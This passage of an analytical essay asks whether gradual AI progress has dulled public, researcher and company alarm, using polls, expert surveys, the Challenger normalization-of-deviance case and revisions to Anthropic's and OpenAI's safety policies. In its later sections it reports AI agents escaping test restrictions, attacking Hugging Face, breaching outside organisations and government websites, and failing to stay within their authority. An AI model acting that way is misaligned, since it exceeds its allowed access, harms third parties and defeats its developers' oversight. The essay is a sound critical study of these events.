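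From 2023 to 2025, worry about AI declined while AI improved and companies kept releasing new models, which fits the boiling-frog claim. If the polls had stopped there, habituation would have looked like a good explanation, although people might also have learned that chatbots were less harmful than they had feared, or have heard fewer warnings.

The recovery in worry is harder to explain by habituation. A habituated reaction normally returns after a pause, but releases did not pause, so something else must have revived the worry. By March 2026, 51% of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to a Quinnipiac poll reported by TechRadar. People who had fully adjusted to the pace of progress, or had learned to expect it, would not have said so.

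There is little sign that familiarity with AI makes people calmer. In late 2024, when concern about AI ending humanity was at its low point, 36% of all adults were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs. However, people who fear AI may read more about it. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 62% of those who had seen AI used but never tried it themselves. This could be because using AI reassures people or because wary people avoid it.

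Comparisons over time slightly favour the second possibility. If using AI reassured people, the country should have become calmer as more people used it. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), from a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, reports that Americans instead became more pessimistic as their use of AI grew. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, the share who reported no use of AI rose from 16% in February and March 2026 to 21% in June and July, though the surveys can't show whether worry put those people off.

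### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of human extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. If Americans had become numb to AI, they should barely have reacted to these events.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll is one of the few that asked the same question repeatedly over these months. On 20 September, 39% of adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That was up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points, so the three-point increase may not be real.

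Comparing polls that word their questions differently can produce a much more dramatic result. In January 2026, a Fox News poll found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly (RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). In May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI development was too fast. On 24–28 September, AP-NORC found 64%, as reported by Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The three pollsters used different samples and different sets of answers, so the drop from May to September doesn't show that the attack on Hugging Face made Americans more relaxed. Only 2% chose "too slow" in YouGov's poll, for instance, compared with 8% in AP-NORC's.

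YouGov's weekly poll for *The Economist* has a similar limit. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers the wave of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The March and May figures can't serve as a baseline for the marked reaction that the headline suggests, because they didn't measure how serious people think the risks are. The March figure was about AI's expected effects on society, and the May figure was about the pace of development.

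Polls about human extinction report very different levels of alarm, but they measured different things. In a Politico poll of 13–15 September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). Later that month, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, 33% saw a high risk of extinction in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

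The polls disagree much less if one counts only the strongest answers. In the Politico poll, 37% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned. Together with the 33% in the October poll, these results suggest that roughly a third of Americans were seriously worried about extinction that autumn, and that many more were a little worried.

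Many voters were worried before the incidents. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The poll ended before the two months from late July, which a Bloomberg article suggested might be remembered as the time when such fears entered public consciousness (insider.gr's *Bloomberg*). Gallup's May survey shows that general unease was also rising before the summer.

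The polls also can't show whether people were reacting to the attack or to the warnings. The Straits Times reported that by 20 September, 69% of Americans had followed the news that large AI companies wanted a slowdown. Someone who became frightened that week might have been thinking about the Hugging Face attack, or about an executive saying that his own industry was moving too fast. The distinction matters to people who expect a warning shot to rouse the public.

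In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, a larger share than for any other danger reported by The Pulse of NH, including the loss of many jobs (65%). This ranking fits the events of the summer, but hacking may also have ranked first in the spring. Quinnipiac and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) both found that Americans worry more about what people will do with AI than about what it might do by itself. This was still true in September, after the incidents in which AI agents exceeded what their developers intended.

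Comparable evidence from outside the United States is scarce. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry also grew in Britain after the September warnings. But Britons hear much of the same English-language news as Americans, so this is weak evidence that the pattern holds more widely.

### The growing political divide

In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

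Liberals and conservatives lived through the same releases and incidents, so if gradual progress automatically dulled alarm, it should have dulled theirs about equally. Some people who called themselves liberals in 2023 may use another label now, but a 19-point rise among liberals and no rise among conservatives suggests a political cause. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, and conservatives may have followed his lead. Conservatives could also have habituated, but that wouldn't explain why liberals did not.

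Democrats and Republicans differ less on milder questions. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of seven points. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, a gap of 16 points. Opinion within a group can therefore shift a good deal without showing in the national average, as it did among young people in Pew's data.

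### Worried people who put other things first

Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Among those who thought extinction likely, only about two in 27 named it. Jain concludes that almost nobody seems too concerned.

This is weaker evidence of complacency than it looks, though it is perhaps the most striking in any of the polls. Voters could name only two issues, so someone who can't pay the rent may name prices and healthcare while sincerely believing that AI could kill their grandchildren. The ranking also depends on other events, so if inflation rises, AI can fall down the list without anyone becoming less afraid of it. "Likely" is also a vague word for people who may never have been asked the question before.

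People give AI a high priority when it doesn't have to compete with other issues. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). That figure probably overstates how much people care, since agreeing requires no trade-off and few people would say that human control is unimportant. Jain's 6% is probably too low, so neither figure is a good estimate.

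Some people are alarmed but see nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night, and that his main worry was job losses, including his own. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Kelly Opp, 62, sounds more like the complacent public of the boiling-frog claim. She expected AI to keep progressing and said the speed didn't really bother her. Theusch and Opp might give similar answers to a pollster who asked only about voting priorities.

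Most people who want action on AI want something short of a ban. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, partly because they wanted to stay ahead of China. People who want to slow AI but not stop it are worried, but they would not necessarily support whatever the most worried experts propose.

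### Researchers' dates and risk estimates

Unlike public polls, surveys of AI researchers cover both when very capable AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, so they can test for habituation. Researchers might be habituated if they come to expect very capable AI sooner but don't think the danger has grown.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of that year's questions were identical to the earlier ones. For one question, respondents assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (e.g. human extinction).

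| Survey | What researchers estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% |
| 2019, by another team | Extremely bad outcome | 2% |
| 2022 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% |
| 2023 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% |
| 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Late 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | 10% |

The 2016 figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the 2019 figure from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). In the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave such machines a 50% chance of existing by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date estimated a year before. The shift was larger for a related question about automating all human jobs. AI Impacts reported that expected dates moved between one and five decades closer across the various questions. Yet the median risk stayed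 at 5%, and the average probability of extreme outcomes, good or bad, fell slightly.

Part of the change might come from which researchers were surveyed. AI Impacts drew about 700 people from two conferences in 2022 but 2,778 from six venues in 2023. Expected dates have also not moved in one direction over the longer run. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, an older survey (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found that experts already put the 50% date around 2040 to 2050 and gave about a one-in-three chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. Its respondents were a different group of people, though, and "bad" covers much more than extinction.

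Who is asked about AI risk can affect the average answer more than several years of AI progress. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a Harvard talk about AI and extinction nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. People who attend such a talk are more worried than most, and before it began, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers.

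The last row of the table may be the first sign of a rise. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. He doesn't name the organiser, but the date matches AI Impacts' fourth survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by AI Impacts, summed up the answers to that survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

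The 2024 median of 10% may not be a rise from the 5% of 2023, unless both figures come from the same version of the question. AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways in 2023. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, according to the journal article by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors. On the version where 51% did, the median was already at least 10%.

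### Why a steady 5% is hard to interpret

If the estimate really did stay the same from 2022 to 2023 while the dates moved closer, researchers may have stopped reacting to new systems because they see them every week. But a researcher who is thinking clearly could also give the same answers.

The question tells respondents to assume that the machines will exist. Their arrival date therefore matters only if an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one. Many researchers would say it is, because there would be less time to make the systems safe. Their overall estimate should then be

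risk = (chance of early arrival × risk if early) + (chance of late arrival × risk if late).

Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 8% if the machines arrive before 2045 and 3% if they arrive later. In 2022 she gives early arrival a 35% chance, so her overall risk is 4.75%. A year later she raises that chance to 50%, a big change in her view of the dates, but her overall risk rises only to 5.5%. She may also have seen more work on safety in the meantime, which would lower it.

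She will probably write 5% both times, since people tend to give round numbers when they are unsure. The medians in the table are all 2%, 5% or 10%. In 2023, 57.8% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. So about a fifth gave an answer from 5% to just under 10%, and most of them presumably wrote exactly 5%. The median falls within this group. To raise it to 10%, about 12 in every 100 researchers would have had to move from 5% or less to 10% or more. Opinion can therefore shift quite a lot without changing the median.

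Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to these percentages altogether. She argues that no data support them and that a figure such as 10% makes a guess look scientific. That is a good reason not to treat 5% as the actual chance of extinction. Her objection matters less for measuring alarm, because even a badly founded estimate can show how worried someone is, provided they use the numbers the same way each time.

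A question with a deadline would be a better test for habituation. If a respondent thinks the machines carry a 5% risk of catastrophe whenever they arrive, and the chance she gives of their arriving before 2050 rises from 40% to 55%, then her estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2050 should rise by more than a third, from 2% to 2.75%. If she leaves it at 2%, she has either rounded or not followed her own reasoning. Asking her for the odds as a fraction, such as 1 in 50 or 1 in 36, would help to show which.

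The test also requires asking the same people each time. *Forecasting AI Progress* included some researchers who had taken part in 2016, but it dates from before ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public precise questions, and later scores their accuracy. In late spring 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population, according to insider.gr. Bloomberg judged from the evidence that AI will probably not kill everyone, but the chances remain worryingly high. If the institute asks the same panellists about both the danger and the arrival date every year, it could find out whether those who move their dates earlier also raise their estimates of the risk.

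Some of the people who build and study AI are alarmed, though they should be the calmest if gradual progress dulls alarm. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

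Journalists seek out people who say such things, so two people can't represent a profession. Surveys are a better guide. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports one in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. A single survey can't show whether that share has grown, but this one makes it unlikely that most researchers have stopped worrying.

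## Whether AI companies' safety limits have shifted

Opinion surveys of researchers can't show whether an AI company's own standards have slipped, because a researcher who wants AI development to slow down may still work for a company that is speeding it up. Diane Vaughan drew the idea of normalization of deviance from NASA, whose standards slipped before it lost the space shuttle *Challenger*.

### The seals on the space shuttle

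*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that gas was eroding O-rings in flight.

On earlier flights, a second O-ring had stopped the gas each time. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that NASA waived its O-ring requirements, allowing some erosion, instead of halting flights to redesign the joint. Engineers also added a heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning.

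NASA repeated the same cycle for years. Engineers found damage, officials acknowledged a possible danger and reviewed the evidence, then they formally accepted the risk and the shuttle flew again. But each review compared the new damage with what the last review had accepted, and hardly at all with the original requirement. In its simplest form, the rule was

new limit = the larger of (old limit) and (damage on the last safe flight).

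Suppose engineers will always accept a tenth more damage than the worst they have seen a shuttle survive. After eight such increases, they accept more than twice the original amount, although nobody approved a rise of more than a tenth at a time. A limit set by this rule can only rise, whereas the moving baseline in the worked example falls again when conditions ease.

Vaughan first suspected that managers had knowingly broken the rules, but she concluded that they and the engineers sincerely believed it was safe to fly. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her calling the process "an incremental descent into poor judgment". In *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that anomalies appeared in many parts on every mission, so eroded seals did not stand out as a warning. NASA responded in much the same way to foam breaking off and hitting the shuttle, until it lost a second shuttle,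 *Columbia*, in 2003.

### The same four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that AI developers are liable to drift as NASA did. They identify four mechanisms in past disasters and find all four in the AI industry.

| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | In AI development, according to Barkett and colleagues |
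|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | *Challenger*'s launch schedule had already slipped several times | Companies and countries are racing, so a test that might delay a release looks like an obstacle |
| False assurance from past success | Each shuttle that returned made the next approval easier | Each model released without catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
| Structural secrecy, where the division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act on them | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant handled small faults informally, without reporting them | Safety teams and executives work apart, and a worrying test result may not affect a release |
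| Weaker independent oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis of the 737 MAX for the American aviation regulator | Companies write, test and enforce their own limits |

Production pressure can also reverse the burden of proof. Managers once had to show that a launch was safe, but when engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, argued against launching *Challenger* in freezing weather, they had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

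The comparison's main weakness is how Barkett and colleagues chose their cases. They picked three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Estimating that would also require studying organisations that had no disaster. If the four mechanisms were present in every organisation that had a disaster and in 80% of those that didn't, finding them in an AI company would raise the odds of disaster by only a quarter, but if they were present in just 10% of the safe organisations, the odds would rise tenfold. Nobody knows which figure is closer. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They take this as a sign that the process is general, but it may also mean that many organisations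 drift for years without a catastrophe.

Barkett and colleagues also concede that the evidence from AI companies could equally come from organisations learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they propose looking at what prompts changes to a company's safety policy. If the company is learning, the changes should follow new information about safety. If it is normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitive events, and the wording should become more permissive over time.

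The test is useful, but it leaves out a third possibility. A company might loosen a rule because of competition while knowing exactly what it is giving up. Barkett and colleagues contrast this kind of deliberate calculation with the sincere mistake that Vaughan described. Separating the two requires asking whether the company admits that its standard has changed and whether it still thinks the danger is serious.

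### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help make dangerous weapons, and required stricter safeguards for models that crossed them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

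Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also turned many hard requirements into public goals, on which Anthropic grades its own progress. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them.

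Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report, for example, had called the highest level of protection against theft of a model "currently not possible".

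In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Habituation explains this change poorly, because Anthropic weakened its commitment while expressing more concern about the danger. Leaders who had got used to the danger would probably have described it as smaller than they once thought. Anthropic instead wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It also said it could have kept the old policy and defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's spirit. That less visible change would have been much closer to NASA's waivers.

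Part of the change came from Anthropic learning that its thresholds were hard to apply. It supported a laboratory trial to measure how much its models helped people with biological work, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. However, uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is at least as good a reason to tighten limits as to loosen them, and Anthropic had added safeguards in earlier doubtful cases. Competition better explains why it gave up the pledge to pause.

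Anthropic argues that stopping alone might achieve little. Suppose that four companies each run a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If one stops, the combined risk falls from about 7.8% to 5.9%. But if its customers and staff move to the other three, and the extra business raises each one's risk to 2.6%, the combined risk is 7.6%. The conclusion depends on how much rivals would speed up, which Anthropic did not estimate in its announcement. A pause might also persuade other companies or governments to act.

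Critics objected as much to the broken promise as to the new rules. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a critic says that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional and that employees had never told him it depended on other companies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the rewrite on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should judge each change on its merits, because companies that fear criticism for any revision will keep rules that don't work. A bad rule is worth changing, but the pledge was valuable largely because people expected Anthropic to keep it even when that became difficult.

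### Smaller revisions

Anthropic issued nine versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and July 2026, the latest being *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) describes some that made the policy stricter and others that loosened it.

| Revision | Main change | Direction | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Time allowed between rounds of testing rises from three months to six | Looser | Rushed tests are worse tests |
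| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and two levels for AI that automates AI research | Mostly stricter | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to cover sophisticated insiders | Looser | A "minor revision" |
| February 2026 | Pledge to pause goes, regular public risk reports arrive | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure | Ambiguous thresholds, little regulation, rules that one company can't meet alone |
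| April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gains the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers | Stricter | None in the log |

The October 2024 change looks most like normalization of deviance. Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It judged that this and a few other lapses had posed minimal risk, then doubled the time allowed to six months. A harmless breach led to a review and a looser rule, much as happened at NASA. But Anthropic's stated reason for the change is sensible, and it published the breach, which makes it less likely that standards will slip unnoticed.

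Anthropic narrowed the security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard to a model. It may have discovered only then that protecting against sophisticated insiders was impractical, or it may have wanted a standard it could meet without delay, but the log doesn't show which.

Anthropic's revisions give mixed results on Barkett and colleagues' test. Most of the stricter changes concern definitions, disclosure and outside review, while the largest loosening concerns whether Anthropic has to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that competition was one reason for it. Five revisions from one company are too few to establish a pattern, especially since Anthropic supplied all the explanations.

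### OpenAI's thresholds and Astra

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The framework bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. An internal group recommends what counts as sufficient, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

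The 2025 revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the adjustment. The clause appears to be a response to competition. It covers a possible future situation and doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI had become less worried.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model it had been testing. The framework's Critical threshold therefore applied, and OpenAI slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Hacking ability had grown over several generations of models, and a threshold that OpenAI had written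 down in advance turned that gradual rise into a yes-or-no decision, much as the freezing point did for the lake.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Two days later the company began releasing Astra to selected customers, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted. The slowdown had lasted less than four weeks. Ending it so soon didn't necessarily break the framework, which requires sufficient safeguards but sets no minimum delay. However, OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were sufficient.

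OpenAI had already announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI attributed the rewrite to models approaching or crossing thresholds it had mostly written in 2023. OpenAI also described its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement can't show whether the new thresholds will be as strict as the old ones.

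### What made companies stop

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that models being tested had done things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that some of the models got onto the internet and broke into other organisations' systems, without serious consequences so far. If gradual progress had made these companies less alarmed, the incidents might have shocked them into action.

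| Date | What came before | Response | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | An Anthropic model approached a weapons threshold | Stricter safeguards | Still in use in February 2026 |
| August 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's test results | OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold | Two weeks for the pause, until 28 August for the large run |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations | Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
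| September 2026 | Further incidents at OpenAI | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Still unclear in December |
| November 2026 | No particular incident, according to Anthropic | Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models and delayed training the next one | Until January or later for the training |

Anthropic's August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes the training environments it paused. The first row shows that, before the incidents, companies responded to gradual gains by adding safeguards while continuing development. OpenAI's August pause was the first time it had halted any AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

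It is hard to say how much of that pause was due to the attack. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named both the attack and Astra's abilities as developments that had added urgency to the company's work. The two came within four weeks of each other, so nobody can separate the effect of the sudden attack from that of the gradual gain in abilities, which had crossed a written threshold.

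The evidence from September is clearer. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, and after agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* attributes the pause directly to these security failures. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

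The September pause is also evidence that OpenAI had not become desensitized. An agent reaching a chatbot was a much smaller event than the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents took part. If OpenAI had been growing used to such incidents, it should have reacted less the second time, but it stopped more of its work. It may have become more sensitive after July, or it may have known that politicians and the press were now watching.

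Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the company's November pause, which would count against the idea that only a shock makes companies stop. But he had first called for a slower pace in September, after a summer of incidents, including his own company's, so the pause may have been a delayed response to them.

### Whether the responses lasted

The pauses were short compared with the pace of progress. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training by six weeks, from November to January. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, less than the usual step from one leading model to the next. The delay could still matter greatly if the company uses the time well. Amodei moved dozens of employees to safety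 and security work and announced that more than 100 others would follow.

Changes in procedure are likely to last longer than the pauses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an expanded monitoring system at OpenAI. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious violation is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for every stage from research to release. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones.

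Four months after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for limits. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, but proposes laws on testing and on how fast AI may improve itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

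All this makes it unlikely that the companies' leaders had stopped caring about safety, though they also have reasons to look cautious. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, while the company faced growing criticism from people who work on AI safety. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that production pressure may not always discourage a pause. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the best practice Anthropic hopes others will copy is "woefully inadequate".

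### Limits that their authors can rewrite

A written limit can keep a baseline fixed only if someone applies the original wording once models reach the limit. OpenAI did so with Astra, at least for a few weeks. Anthropic rewrote its strictest requirements before its models reached them, and OpenAI began its own rewrite as its models reached the thresholds. Companies have a good reason to revise a limit at that point, because they finally know enough about the danger to see the flaws in the old wording, but they may also do it for the bad reason that the limit is about to restrict them for the first time.

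The way a company measures a model against a safety threshold can shift even when the threshold's wording stays the same. Two weeks before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A less careful company could have used the same uncertainty to keep declaring that no model had crossed the threshold.

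Written limits have been better at making changes visible than at preventing them. A comparison of versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy shows that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and deadlines of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. NASA's reviewers also had the original requirement on file, but they had stopped judging the seals by it.

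Companies could make a limit firmer by testing each new model against both the old and new wording, just as the Arena study used frozen models to see whether voters had changed. If a model passed only under the new wording, the revision would clearly have made the difference. Companies could also adopt a rule that no loosening takes effect for a year, which would prevent them from relaxing a limit for a model they were about to release. Both measures would depend on the company's goodwill unless an outside body could enforce them. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but publication alone doesn't stop a company from weakening one.

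Outsiders also have to be able to check the measurements. OpenAI proposes to base shared thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Webtekno points out that OpenAI calculated its published figures on private code, so nobody else can verify them, and proposed no way to enforce the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

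Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its training delay is due to end that month, and Amodei has said he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on safety. If Anthropic states what would satisfy him before he decides, outsiders will be able to judge his decision against that standard.
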